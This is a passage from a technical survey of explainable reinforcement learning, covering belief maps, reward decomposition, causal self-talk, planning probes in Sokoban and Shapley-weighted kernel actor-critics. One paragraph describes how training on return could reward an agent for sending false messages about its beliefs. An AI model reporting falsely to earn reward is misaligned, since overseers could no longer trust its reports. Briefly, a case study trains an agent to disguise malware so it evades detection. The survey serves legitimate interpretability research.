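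$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The step size and next action are the same as in the update to $Q$. If each state and action has a fixed reward $R(x,b)$ and both tables start at zero, then after every update

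$$\sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\, R(x,b) = Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero. If the equation holds before an update, then multiplying each entry in the update to $H$ by its reward and summing turns $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ into $r$ and each $H$ into the matching $Q$. The result is the Q-learning update, so the equation still holds afterwards.

Because the equation holds even when $Q$ is badly wrong, the map can show what a mistaken estimate was based on. In one example, a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of past experience stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map overstated the chance of going over 21 after taking another card. Simulating the agent's play would have shown the true chance instead, so it would not have revealed why the agent stopped early.

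The equation can hold even if the map is wrong, because moving expected visits between two states with the same reward leaves the sum unchanged. Yau and colleagues confirmed the equation numerically in every environment, but this mainly checks their code. The better reason to trust the map, $H$, is that it has gone through the same updates as $Q$. However, $H$ has no causal faithfulness in Roy and colleagues' sense, since the agent acts on $Q$ and would behave the same if someone overwrote $H$.

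### Could someone recover the map after training?

Yau and colleagues say they have proved that no post-hoc method can produce such explanations in general. In their example, one action in the starting state $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ and the other leads to $s_2$. In each of those states, the better action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both actions in $s_0$ are therefore worth 2, and a person who knows only that $s_0$ is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

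This example proves less than claimed. A person with the whole Q-table and a simulator could force either action in $s_0$, let the agent continue, and record what happens. After the first action, the agent reaches $s_1$ and takes the better action there, so no ambiguity remains. The proof does not rule out forecasts of this kind. For example, the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) learns which outcomes to expect at each future step, both for the best action and for worse ones.

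But a forecast of what will happen can't always show which experiences a value estimate was learned from. Suppose that going left leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and that each room contains a reward of 2. Two agents have learned what each room is worth from games that started inside them. When they went left in training, the first agent happened to reach only X and the second only Y. Both value going left at 2, and their Q-tables are identical, so simulating either agent would show both rooms equally often. Yet the first agent's belief map for going left contains only X, and the second's contains only Y. No method can detect this difference from the Q-tables and the environment alone.

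A complete training log would distinguish them. Anyone who had saved each transition in the order the agent learned from it could replay the updates later and compute $H$ exactly. Yau and colleagues are therefore right that the information has to be collected during training, but the explanation can be learned afterwards. Someone who only wants to know what the agent will do next can simulate the finished policy instead.

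An agent can also learn to split its value function after its initial training. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* reports that retraining Atari agents to split their value by future time step has little effect on performance. The split then describes the retrained agent, which may base its estimates on different information than the original did.

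The guarantee for belief maps doesn't hold with neural networks, because randomly initialised networks don't start at zero. Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The maps also grow quickly. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they divided the possible states into 162 boxes. With two actions, a full set of maps has $324^2$, or about 105,000, entries. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems.

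### Ranking actions by predicted events

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) make the agent use readable forecasts to rank its actions. The designer chooses features of the environment, such as fuel use or damage to a base. One network predicts the discounted total of every feature after an action, $Q_F(s,a)$, and a second network $C$ converts these predictions into a value:

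$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the types of reward and $C$ adds them up. The prediction network learns from the observed features and bootstraps from the action with the highest overall value. $C$ learns from the reward while the prediction network is held fixed. As with separately trained concept bottlenecks, training on the reward therefore never causes the predictions to encode hidden information, although $C$ could still use any that they encode by accident.

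If $C$ is not linear, it is less obvious how much each prediction contributed to a choice. Let $x^a$ and $x^b$ be the predictions for two actions. Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope of $C$ along a straight line between them:

$$w_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b + u(x^a - x^b)\big)\,du, \qquad Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i w_i\,(x^a_i - x^b_i)$$

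They call an explanation sound if it satisfies the second equation, meaning the contributions add up to the whole preference. This is a weak requirement. Suppose $C$ multiplies two predictions, and both are 1 for one action and 0 for the other. Integrated gradients gives each prediction a contribution of ½, but giving the first all the credit would also be sound.

They tested the predictions more directly by simulating the current policy from a set of test states and comparing the results with what the network had predicted. In all three environments, the error was small by the end of training. In Lunar Lander and the pole-balancing task, the agents' returns over ten runs were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary Q-networks.

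The third environment was Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II. An agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with. A network of the same shape consistently failed to learn when it wasn't trained to predict the features. The 17 numbers evidently make a very tight bottleneck, which training on the features made workable. With 131 numbers, the network without feature training did learn, though more slowly.

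The explanations also exposed mistakes. Against a new opponent, the Tug of War agent lost its bottom base despite having enough money to defend it. The damage it predicted it would do in the top lane contributed most to its choice. Lin and colleagues think the agent made this mistake because it had never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation identifies the prediction that decided the move, but their account of where that prediction came from is a hypothesis, like the ones Atrey and colleagues tested for saliency maps. Training the agent against more varied opponents would test this hypothesis.

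### Masks for each part of the value

Knowing that the collision value decided an action doesn't tell a person what in the image made that value so low. Saulières lists several works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. One way to fill this gap is to learn a mask for each kind of reward, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They train the masks with four aims:

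- The features the masks apply to should stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the displayed score.
- The masked state should contain enough information to predict its reward or choose good actions.
- The masks should be small.
- Masks for different rewards should share as little information as possible.

The first of two versions, R-Mask, predicts the immediate rewards from the masked states, while its Q-functions still take the full state as input. The predicted rewards help train the Q-functions, so the module influences learning, but its masks don't limit what the agent uses to act. In the second version, Q-Mask, each Q-function takes only its own masked state as input, so the agent can use only the information that the masks keep. Q-Mask is also given the true value of each kind of reward, while R-Mask must learn the split from the total.

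Lu and colleagues measured fidelity by how often the R-Mask agent would choose the same action from the masked states as from the full state. They didn't report this for Q-Mask, which always acts on masked states. "Lite" is R-Mask without the last two aims. Mask size is the masked state's size as a fraction of the full state's.

| Game | Version | Same action | Mask size | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
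| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 14.5 |
| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 12.5 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | 13.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 | 27.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 | 29.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask | – | 0.0003 | 19.8 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, hiding the parts of the input that R-Mask leaves out changed the agent's action about a third of the time. Some of these changes may be due to the Q-functions receiving unfamiliar input, but the masks can't be treated as a full explanation of the agent's choice. Masking with the Lite version changed the action less often, which is unsurprising because its masks hide very little.

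Q-Mask's tiny mask in Ms. Pac-Man is also hard to interpret. An agent that could see only 0.03% of the game would probably not earn 70% of R-Mask's return. The masks are continuous weights, so they may have made all the features very small, and later layers can scale them back up, as with Nikulin and colleagues' attention maps.

Lu and colleagues found R-Mask's pictures more distinct in the Atari games, and suspected that Q-Mask had learned to associate rewards with changes in the displayed score. R-Mask also had better returns, but its masks don't constrain the agent's actions.

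Lu and colleagues got the opposite result in a small test where they knew which masks to expect. On a 4 × 4 grid, the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The state consists of the coordinates of the agent, the treasure and the monster. The ideal treasure mask hides the monster's coordinates, and the ideal monster mask hides the treasure's. Over ten runs, the average deviation from these masks was 0.51 for Q-Mask and 1.91 for R-Mask. Lu and colleagues count anything below 1 as effective. The average returns were 1.97 for Q-Mask and 2.00 for R-Mask, so comparing returns would not have shown that R-Mask's masks were much worse.

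However, the ideal treasure mask is correct only for the immediate reward. Both versions bootstrap from the action that is best for the total, so the treasure's long-run value depends on how the agent avoids the monster. Suppose the treasure is two squares away. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth 1.90 if the way is clear, but 1.71 if the monster blocks the way and the agent has to take a four-step route around it. Estimating the treasure's value accurately therefore requires the monster's coordinates, and a mask that hides them simplifies the explanation but makes the estimate worse.

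### Influence predictors that don't choose the action

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) also learn one value for each source of reward, but leave the agent's own value function and policy unchanged. Their influence predictors learn from the agent's experience while it trains, using the target

$$|r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

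where $U_c$ is the influence of source $c$. To explain why an agent didn't take the route a user expected, the system simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. It then produces a sentence such as one saying that the other route passes close to dangerous stairs.

As in HRA, each predictor bootstraps from its own best action. Because of the absolute value, the best action for the stairs predictor is the one that leads to the stairs fastest. The predictor therefore estimates how easily the agent could fall down the stairs if it tried to, rather than how likely it is to fall when following its policy. This may be a reasonable measure of danger, but the agent doesn't use it to choose its route.

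Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations with 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent in a simple grid would go up or down. Of the people who saw these explanations, 86% got both scored predictions right, compared with 67% who saw average Q-values, 63% who saw a heatmap of the agent's values and 55% who saw no explanation. Only the difference from the no-explanation group was statistically significant. The study measures simulatability rather than faithfulness.

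To test faithfulness, they subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and checked whether the action with the highest result was the agent's. The two matched in 72% of cases overall and in 83% of cases where at least one influence was above 0.1. A classifier trained to predict the agent's actions from the influences reached 76%. With reward decomposition, the action with the highest sum would match the agent's in 100% of cases by definition, because the agent acts on that sum.

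When the positive influence was at least 0.2, it alone predicted the agent's action every time. These figures measure only correlational faithfulness, so a sentence about the stairs could be wrong even when the predicted action is right. An experimenter could test whether the agent took the longer route because of the stairs by removing them and seeing whether it then took the shorter one.

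## Reports of the agent's beliefs, and agents trained to act on them

Removing the stairs tests an explanation by changing the environment. A test of causal faithfulness changes the explanation instead, so it only works if the agent uses the explanation. Roy and colleagues at DeepMind developed causal self-talk, a method that trains agents to report what they have learned about their surroundings and to act on those reports. Their experiments are especially informative because they connect the same kind of explanation module to the same agent in several ways and compare the results on one task.

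Roy and colleagues treat explaining an agent as building a model of it. Tim Miller had already argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that an agent needs a model of its own decision making used only for explanation. Roy and colleagues go further by making the agent depend on this model, so that a person can check the model by altering it.

### Finding the right duck

Their task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. The ducks look identical, but each is tagged "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and earns a reward if it bumps into the duck with that tag. Bumping into any duck ends the trial, and the next trial begins with a new instruction. To read a tag, the agent has to enter the room and look straight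 at the duck.

The tags usually stay where they are between trials, but 10% of the time the environment shuffles them. An episode lasts 5,000 steps and contains many trials, so an agent benefits from remembering which tag is where. It can then go straight to the right room, while an agent that has to search will enter 2.5 rooms on average.

The explanation module takes the agent's memory $m_t$, a recurrent network with 512 units, as input and outputs a probability distribution over messages, $q(z_t)$. The message $z_t$ is a random sample from it. In the one-hot form, the message has four parts, one per tag, each naming a room. In the language form, it is a single sentence, such as "The gavagai is in the red room", which covers only the tag in the current instruction.

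Roy and colleagues train the module on the true locations of the tags, but because the module can read only the agent's memory, it learns to report what the agent has information about. Suppose the agent saw the dax in the red room during the last trial. At the start of the next trial, the most accurate report gives the red room a probability of 92.5%, which is a 90% chance that the tags were not shuffled plus a 2.5% chance that they were shuffled but the dax stayed in the red room. A "belief" here is information in the memory about the state of the world.

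### A message that repeats the memory

Roy and colleagues' first baseline is an ordinary side decoder, whose message goes nowhere.

The obvious repair is to feed the message back to the agent with its next observation:

$$m_{t+1} = f_\theta([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_t)$$

Roy and colleagues call this a re-routed decoder. It creates a path from the message to the action, but training gives the agent no reason to use it. The module computes $z_t$ from $m_t$, and the update already receives $m_t$ directly. Write $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For any fact $y$ about the environment or the agent's past,

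$$I(z_t;\, y \mid m_t) = 0$$

so the message adds nothing to the memory, and an agent that ignores it can earn just as much reward.

Random sampling makes the message even less useful. If the agent hasn't yet seen any tags, each part of a one-hot message names a room at random, independently of the others. The four parts name four different rooms in only 24 of 256 cases (about 9%), so the message usually contradicts itself, while the memory correctly contains no information about the tags.

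Unlike a concept bottleneck, a re-routed decoder leaves the memory as a second route to the action, which carries the same information and more.

### Resetting the memory

Causal self-talk closes the second route from time to time. It replaces the memory $m_t$ with an earlier one, $m_{t'}$, but keeps the current message and the next observation:

$$m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} = f_\theta([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'}), \qquad \pi_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} = h_\theta\big(m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')}\big)$$

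In all the experiments $t' = 0$, so a reset erases everything since the start of the episode. At that step, only the message can carry forward what the agent has learned during the episode. Suppose the agent has found the dax in the red room and then loses its memory. It can go straight to the red room if it uses the message, but otherwise it has to search again.

Roy and colleagues compare three objectives for what the agent should do after a reset.

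The first, CST-RL, resets the agent's memory during play with a probability of 0.03 at each step, or about 150 times per episode. The agent then continues with its reset memory, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return from there, $\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}]$. This needs no extra loss, but the agent has to gather experience while acting with a reset memory.

The second, CST-MR, trains the agent to reconstruct the memory it would have had without the reset:

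$$L_{\text{MR}} = \big\lVert m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} - m_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

This objective uses recorded experience, with a simulated reset at every step. The agent has to rebuild its state of 512 units from a short message and one new observation. If each part of the one-hot message names one of four rooms, the whole message carries at most 8 bits, and a sentence with one tag and one room carries at most 4.

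The third, CST-PD, uses policy distillation, which trains one policy to imitate another. Here the agent with the reset memory imitates the agent with its memory intact:

$$L_{\text{PD}} = \sum_{\Delta t > 0} \gamma(\Delta t)\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_{t+\Delta t} \,\Big\|\, \pi_{t+\Delta t}^{(t \leftarrow t')}\Big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This objective also uses recorded experience. The sum runs over blocks of random length, averaging about 33 steps, and weights every step in a block equally. The agent doesn't need to recover anything in its memory that has no effect on its actions.

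Imitation and reward can favour different behaviour. Suppose an agent habitually checks the blue room first, even when its memory contains the dax's location. Policy distillation would train the reset agent to check the blue room first too, while training on the return would favour going straight to the dax. This makes policy distillation the more natural choice for explaining an agent as it already behaves.

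### Results on the two measures of faithfulness

Roy and colleagues measure correlational faithfulness whenever the agent is in the central room. They record the probability that the module's output gives to the room the agent visits next, whether or not the correct duck is there. When the module outputs sentences, they compare the probabilities of the four possible rooms. An honest report can score low on this measure, because an agent with no information about the tag should give each room a probability of 25%.

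To measure causal faithfulness, they insert a message at the start of each trial that names a randomly chosen room as the location of the requested tag, then record how often the agent goes to that room next. An agent that ignores the message will go there about a quarter of the time by chance.

The results are averages over five to ten training runs per method, shown as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals. Correlational faithfulness was about the same for causal self-talk and the two baseline decoders. On causal faithfulness, however, the ordinary decoder can't do better than chance, and the re-routed decoder did only very slightly better than chance. With one-hot messages, all three versions of causal self-talk did substantially better than either decoder.

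The results were weaker with sentences. Training on the return still worked best, and policy distillation had a moderate effect. Memory reconstruction either disrupted policy learning or failed to make the policy follow the messages. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because each sentence covers only one tag. After a reset, an agent with a one-hot message still has the locations of all four tags, while an agent with a sentence has to search again when the instruction names a different tag.

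Roy and colleagues report that all their agents earned similarly high returns, so neither the returns nor correlational faithfulness would have shown which agents could act on their own messages.

However, inserting a message has a strong effect only if the experimenter also resets the memory, so the causal test shows how the agent acts when it has the message but not its memory. During ordinary play the intact memory makes the message redundant, and the agent may choose a room directly from memory. Even perfect policy distillation would show only that the message is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour, not that the agent normally relies on it. A stricter test would be to leave the memory intact, insert a message that contradicts it, and see which one the agent follows.

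### Steering the agent with true messages

An agent that follows inserted messages can also benefit from information a person gives it. To test this, Roy and colleagues shuffled the tags before every trial, so the agent's memory of earlier trials was useless. They inserted a message with the true locations or, for sentences, the location of the requested tag. They compared the agent's return with its return without help, both when the tags moved before every trial and when they never moved.

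The messages helped, and agents trained on the return made the best use of them. Such messages are a useful way to control an agent, and their success confirms that the agent interprets the words as a person would. A private code of the kind that Jethani and colleagues found would fail here, because a person writing an ordinary message wouldn't use it.

The method worked in a task that suits it, because the simulator supplies the true location of every tag and four locations are nearly all the agent needs to remember. In a more complicated environment, a short message would leave out much of what matters, and the agent would lose that information when its memory was reset to the start of the episode. Roy and colleagues propose resetting to more recent memories instead, so that the agent learns to combine a message with what it still remembers. This would also provide far more training examples,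 since a 5,000-step episode has about 12.5 million pairs of a current step and an earlier one.

In DaxDucks, honest messages also earn the most reward, which Roy and colleagues warn may explain why training on the return worked so well. Suppose the dax is in the red room, the direct route there is blocked, the only way around is through the blue room, and the message can name only one room. An honest message may send the reset agent into the obstacle, while a false one naming the blue room may get it to the dax sooner. Training on the return would then encourage the false message, which training on the true locations would discourage.

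### Writing a plan into an ordinary agent's memory

The messages in Roy and colleagues' work describe where things are, but a full explanation of an agent's action would also include its plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the memory of an agent that nobody had trained to report them, and steered the agent by changing those plans.

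The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained small linear decoders to predict, from a single square's numbers, whether the agent would step onto that square later and from which direction. A second set of decoders predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than decoders that received only the board.

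These are ordinary side decoders, so changing their output does nothing. But a linear decoder scores each answer $k$ by multiplying the memory $g$ by a vector $w_k$, and an experimenter can add that vector to the memory:

$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad w_k^\top g' = w_k^\top g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

This raises the decoder's score for $k$ by changing what the agent itself uses. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random vectors of similar size.

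| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the decoders' own vectors did better in every layer.

This post-hoc method passed a test that causal self-talk has not yet passed, because the agent's memory was otherwise intact. But the method works only if the agent stores its plans in a form that a linear decoder can read and change. Bush and colleagues also had to repeat the "never" edits at every step, and they tested the agent on levels they designed for the purpose.

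### Training networks to respond to edits

If a network doesn't respond properly to such edits, further training can change that. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this for image and tabular classifiers. They first train a decoder $q$ to read concepts from the network's activations $a$. When a person supplies corrected concepts $c'$, they search for new activations $a'$ that match the correction and stay close to the old ones, by minimising

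$$\lambda\, L_C\big(q(a'),\, c'\big) + d(a, a')$$

where $L_C$ is the concept loss and $d$ is a distance. The later layers then learn to give the right answer from $a'$. The extra training made corrections more effective, and on chest X-rays the networks responded to them better than concept bottleneck models did.

Laguna and colleagues measure a network's "intervenability" by how much its error falls when someone corrects its concepts. A network could therefore score well by making larger errors before the correction. They acknowledge that maximising this measure alone may reduce accuracy. The extra training also changes the network, so a successful edit afterwards doesn't show that the original network used the concept.

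The network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) runs such experiments on itself. It intervenes on its own parts, learns to predict the effects, and then has to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. It could learn which parts duplicate one another, but had difficulty with parts whose effects depend on one another. Acting on these predictions wasn't always better than acting directly on the results of interventions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to make similar predictions about their own activations.

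Some language-model agents choose each action without seeing the history of earlier steps. In Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues' *ABBEL* (2025), the model writes a short summary of what it has learned, then chooses its next action from only that summary and the task instructions. In a comparison condition, the model has both the summary and the full history, much like a re-routed decoder. Lidayan and colleagues found that models in this condition often worked out their beliefs again from the history, as one would expect if the summary is redundant.

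Models can perform worse with only the summary than with the full history. Across five tasks, including the word game Wordle, success rates fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lidayan and colleagues reduced the gap in a coding task from 21% to 8% by rewarding summaries from which past information could be reconstructed. This resembles Roy and colleagues' memory reconstruction, but the target is a readable record instead of a network's state.

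*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked language models' beliefs and action preferences as they reasoned about moves in grid worlds. Reported uncertainty fell as the models approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in preferred action.

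## Importance weights that steer policy learning

In causal self-talk, an explanation affects what the agent does next, but explanations can also affect what an agent learns. If an agent could estimate which features, time steps or past experiences matter most, it could concentrate its learning on them, and a person could read the same estimates as an explanation. Concept-PPO does something like this with importance values based on human labels. The methods in this section calculate importance weights from the agent's own networks and experience, so they don't need those labels, but nothing outside the agent corrects the weights if they are wrong.

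### Shapley values that set how far an update spreads

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSA2C, a method that uses Shapley values to control how an agent generalises from one state to another. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

The policy in RSA2C is not a neural network. It stores a dictionary of states $s_j$ that the agent has visited, up to 384 of them in the simplest task and 4,096 in the hardest, with a coefficient $c_j$ for each. Leaving out a constant matrix, its average action in state $s$ is

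$$h(s) = \sum_j \kappa(s, s_j)\, c_j, \qquad \kappa(s, s_j) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s - s_j)^\top W (s - s_j)\Big)$$

and the agent adds random noise to this average to explore. The function $\kappa$ is a kernel, which measures how similar two states are on a scale from 0 to 1. $W$ is a diagonal matrix with one importance weight per feature.

If two states differ by 1 in a feature with a weight of 2 and are otherwise identical, their similarity is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If the feature's weight is 0.1, their similarity is $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$.

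These similarities determine how far each update spreads. After trying action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm changes the policy everywhere at once:

$$h(\cdot) \leftarrow h(\cdot) + \eta_\theta\, A(s,a)\, \frac{a - h(s)}{\sigma^2}\, \kappa(s, \cdot)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the agent tries an action 0.5 above its average, the advantage is 1, the variance is 0.25 and the step size is 0.1. The average action in that state then rises by 0.2. It rises by 0.19 in a state that differs by 1 in the feature with the low weight, but only by 0.07 in one that differs by 1 in the feature with the high weight. The policy therefore learns nearly the same action for states that differ only in unimportant features, and can learn different actions for states that differ in important ones.

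The weights come from the value critic, which estimates $V(s)$. In the Shapley formula, $v(C)$ is the critic's average estimate when only the features in $C$ keep their current values. Li and colleagues fill in the other features in two ways. The version called KME draws them from all the states the agent visits, whatever the values of the features in $C$. The version called CME draws them only from states that match the current one on $C$. (The abstract attaches the labels "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" to the wrong versions. According to the equations, KME is the off-manifold, or interventional, one.)

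In Pendulum, their simplest task, the agent has to swing a rod upright and balance it, observing the cosine and sine of the rod's angle and its angular velocity. KME can combine a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, although no angle has both, so it evaluates the critic on states that never occurred in training. CME uses only sines that can occur with the current cosine, but it can then assign importance to a feature that doesn't affect the critic's output, as happened with the robot's second sensor.

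Li and colleagues define the importances as non-negative and raise any below a fixed minimum to that minimum. Shapley values can be negative, though, and if the method replaced negative values with the minimum, a feature that made the current state much worse than average would count as unimportant.

### Keeping the critic out of the loop

RSA2C also has a separate critic for the advantage. The policy and this advantage critic use the weighted kernel, while the value critic has its own dictionary and an unweighted kernel. Li and colleagues leave the value critic unweighted because weighting it would make its estimates depend on importances calculated from those same estimates, and because any error in the importances could grow.

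For example, suppose a feature receives a very low weight by mistake early in training. A value critic with the weighted kernel would then treat states that differ only in this feature as almost identical and give them almost the same value. Because the feature would hardly affect the critic's estimates, its weight would stay low after the next Shapley calculation.

Even with an unweighted critic, changing the weights can disturb the policy because it alters every similarity in $h(s)$. If a stored state has a coefficient of 2 and differs from the current state by 1 in one feature, lowering that feature's weight from 2 to 1 raises the stored state's contribution from 0.74 to 1.21. This changes the agent's action without any new experience.

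The critic therefore has to learn faster than the policy, so that the weights are fairly stable by the time the policy uses them. In the convergence proof, the critic's step size shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$ and the policy's in proportion to $t^{-3/4}$, so the policy moves more and more slowly relative to the critic. (A condition in the main text implies the reverse, but the appendix and the explanation around it agree with the proof.)

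Under several assumptions about the environment and the kernels, Li and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible one is at most

$$\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma} + C\,B(\varepsilon) + O\!\left(\frac{\log^2 T}{(1-\gamma)\,T^{1/4}}\right)$$

after $T$ steps. Here $\zeta$ is the error that remains because the advantage critic can't represent every function, and $B(\varepsilon)$ is the cost of disturbing the observations by up to $\varepsilon$, which vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the last term takes 16 times as many steps. The result concerns the return. It provides no assurance that a feature with a high weight matters to the policy.

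### Returns with and without learned weights

Li and colleagues tested RSA2C on Pendulum and on two simulated walking robots, the two-legged BipedalWalker and the four-legged Ant. The table gives returns over 10 random seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic), like PPO, is a standard algorithm that uses neural networks.

| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C with KME | −139.8 ± 26.0 | 279.2 ± 6.7 | 962 ± 7 |
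| RSA2C with CME | −141.9 ± 26.8 | 275.7 ± 13.4 | 971 ± 15 |
| Same weight for every feature | −693.1 ± 334.8 | 264.9 ± 30.0 | 957 ± 10 |
| No Shapley weights | −719.0 ± 69.2 | 263.9 ± 16.6 | 954 ± 14 |
| Earlier kernel actor-critic | −899.9 ± 285.4 | 224.9 ± 48.0 | 965 ± 16 |
| SAC | −160.5 ± 41.2 | 313.5 ± 2.4 | 3,764 ± 972 |
| PPO | −204.8 ± 85.3 | 201.9 ± 33.9 | 677 ± 73 |

With the learned weights, a method that had failed on Pendulum matched SAC. The weights added about 5% on BipedalWalker and made almost no difference on Ant. All the kernel methods reached about a quarter of SAC's return on Ant, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limits of this kind of function in complicated environments.

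KME's weights may have produced the large gain on Pendulum by correcting for the features' different scales. The cosine and sine range from −1 to 1, but the angular velocity ranges from −8 to 8. With a weight of 1 on every feature, two states whose velocities differ by 4 have a similarity of only 0.0003, so a policy that learns what to do at one speed learns almost nothing about the other. Lowering the velocity's weight to 0.1 raises the similarity to 0.45. By the end of training, KME ranked the velocity as the least important of the three features. A designer could also correct for scale by dividing each feature by its range, but the experiments don't include this comparison.

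Li and colleagues also credit the learned weights with making the agent robust to noise in its observations. The Pendulum results support this. With added noise of variance 0.01, the KME version lost 14 points and the version with equal weights lost 69. On BipedalWalker, however, KME lost 6 points and the version with equal weights lost less than 1. On Ant, the earlier kernel method lost 6 points and KME lost 7. Some of the robustness must come from the kernels themselves.

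The weights take fairly little compute. On BipedalWalker, KME needed about 10% more arithmetic per iteration than the version with no Shapley weights, and CME needed about four times as much, though CME's running time was only 7% longer than KME's. RSA2C converged in 610 seconds on Pendulum with KME, compared with 213 for SAC. On Ant it took 508 seconds and SAC took 10,288, but SAC was still improving long after RSA2C had levelled off at a much lower return.

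Kernel methods give each $v(C)$ as a formula, so calculating exact Shapley values does not require sampling states. But Ant's 105 features have about $4 \times 10^{31}$ subsets, so any practical calculation needs a further shortcut.

### What the weights explain

The importances that shape the policy are Shapley values of the critic, so at best they explain why the critic assigns a state a high or low value. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that they also explain the learned policy.

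In the earlier example of a corridor where the agent always moves forward, RSA2C could give the distance to the exit a high weight, because it affects the critic's estimate even though it doesn't affect the action. That weight would slow learning, because the agent would have to learn to move forward separately at each distance.

The weights do constrain the policy to some extent. Differentiating $h$ shows how strongly the average action responds to feature $i$, whose weight is $w_i$:

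$$\frac{\partial h(s)}{\partial s_i} = -\,w_i \sum_j (s_i - s_{j,i})\, \kappa(s, s_j)\, c_j$$

If $w_i$ is close to zero, the policy can barely respond to the feature unless the coefficients are large enough to compensate, so a low weight is some evidence that the policy ignores the feature. A high weight allows the policy to respond but is only weak evidence that it does, because the sum may still be zero, as it would be for the distance in the corridor. Changing one feature at a time and recording the finished policy's action would show whether the policy responds to that feature.

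Li and colleagues plot the Shapley values during training but don't report a test of this kind. They argue from the plots that the weights make physical sense. With KME on Pendulum, the cosine and velocity mattered most at first, and they say these features determine whether the rod can gather enough momentum to swing up. With CME, the sine was prominent early on, which they explain by its role in choosing the direction of the swing. Because a plausible physical explanation was available for each ranking, the explanations can't show that either ranking is right.

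CME's weights are spread more evenly over the features, and the paper also regards them as more informative for that reason. But CME spreads credit over correlated features anyway, so the even spread isn't evidence of a better explanation.

### Restarting from critical states

RSA2C recalculates its weights throughout training. *RICE* instead explains a policy post hoc, once it has stopped improving, and uses the explanation to decide where to train the policy further.

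The explanation comes from a simplified version of StateMask, whose mask network finds the steps where random actions do no harm. The simplified network maximises the return plus a small bonus $\alpha$ each time it substitutes a random action ($b_t = 1$):

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\, b_t$$

Further training then repeats this procedure:

1. With probability $p$, run the agent for an episode, find the state that the mask network rates most important, and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, begin from an ordinary starting state.
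2. Let the agent play on from there, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update the policy with PPO.

The best values of $p$ were usually 0.25 and 0.5. The mixture mattered in a case study on disguising malware to evade a detector. The original agent succeeded 33.8% of the time. After training only from critical states, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when started from those states, but only 36.2% when started normally. Training with both kinds of start raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the exploration reward raised it to 68.2%.

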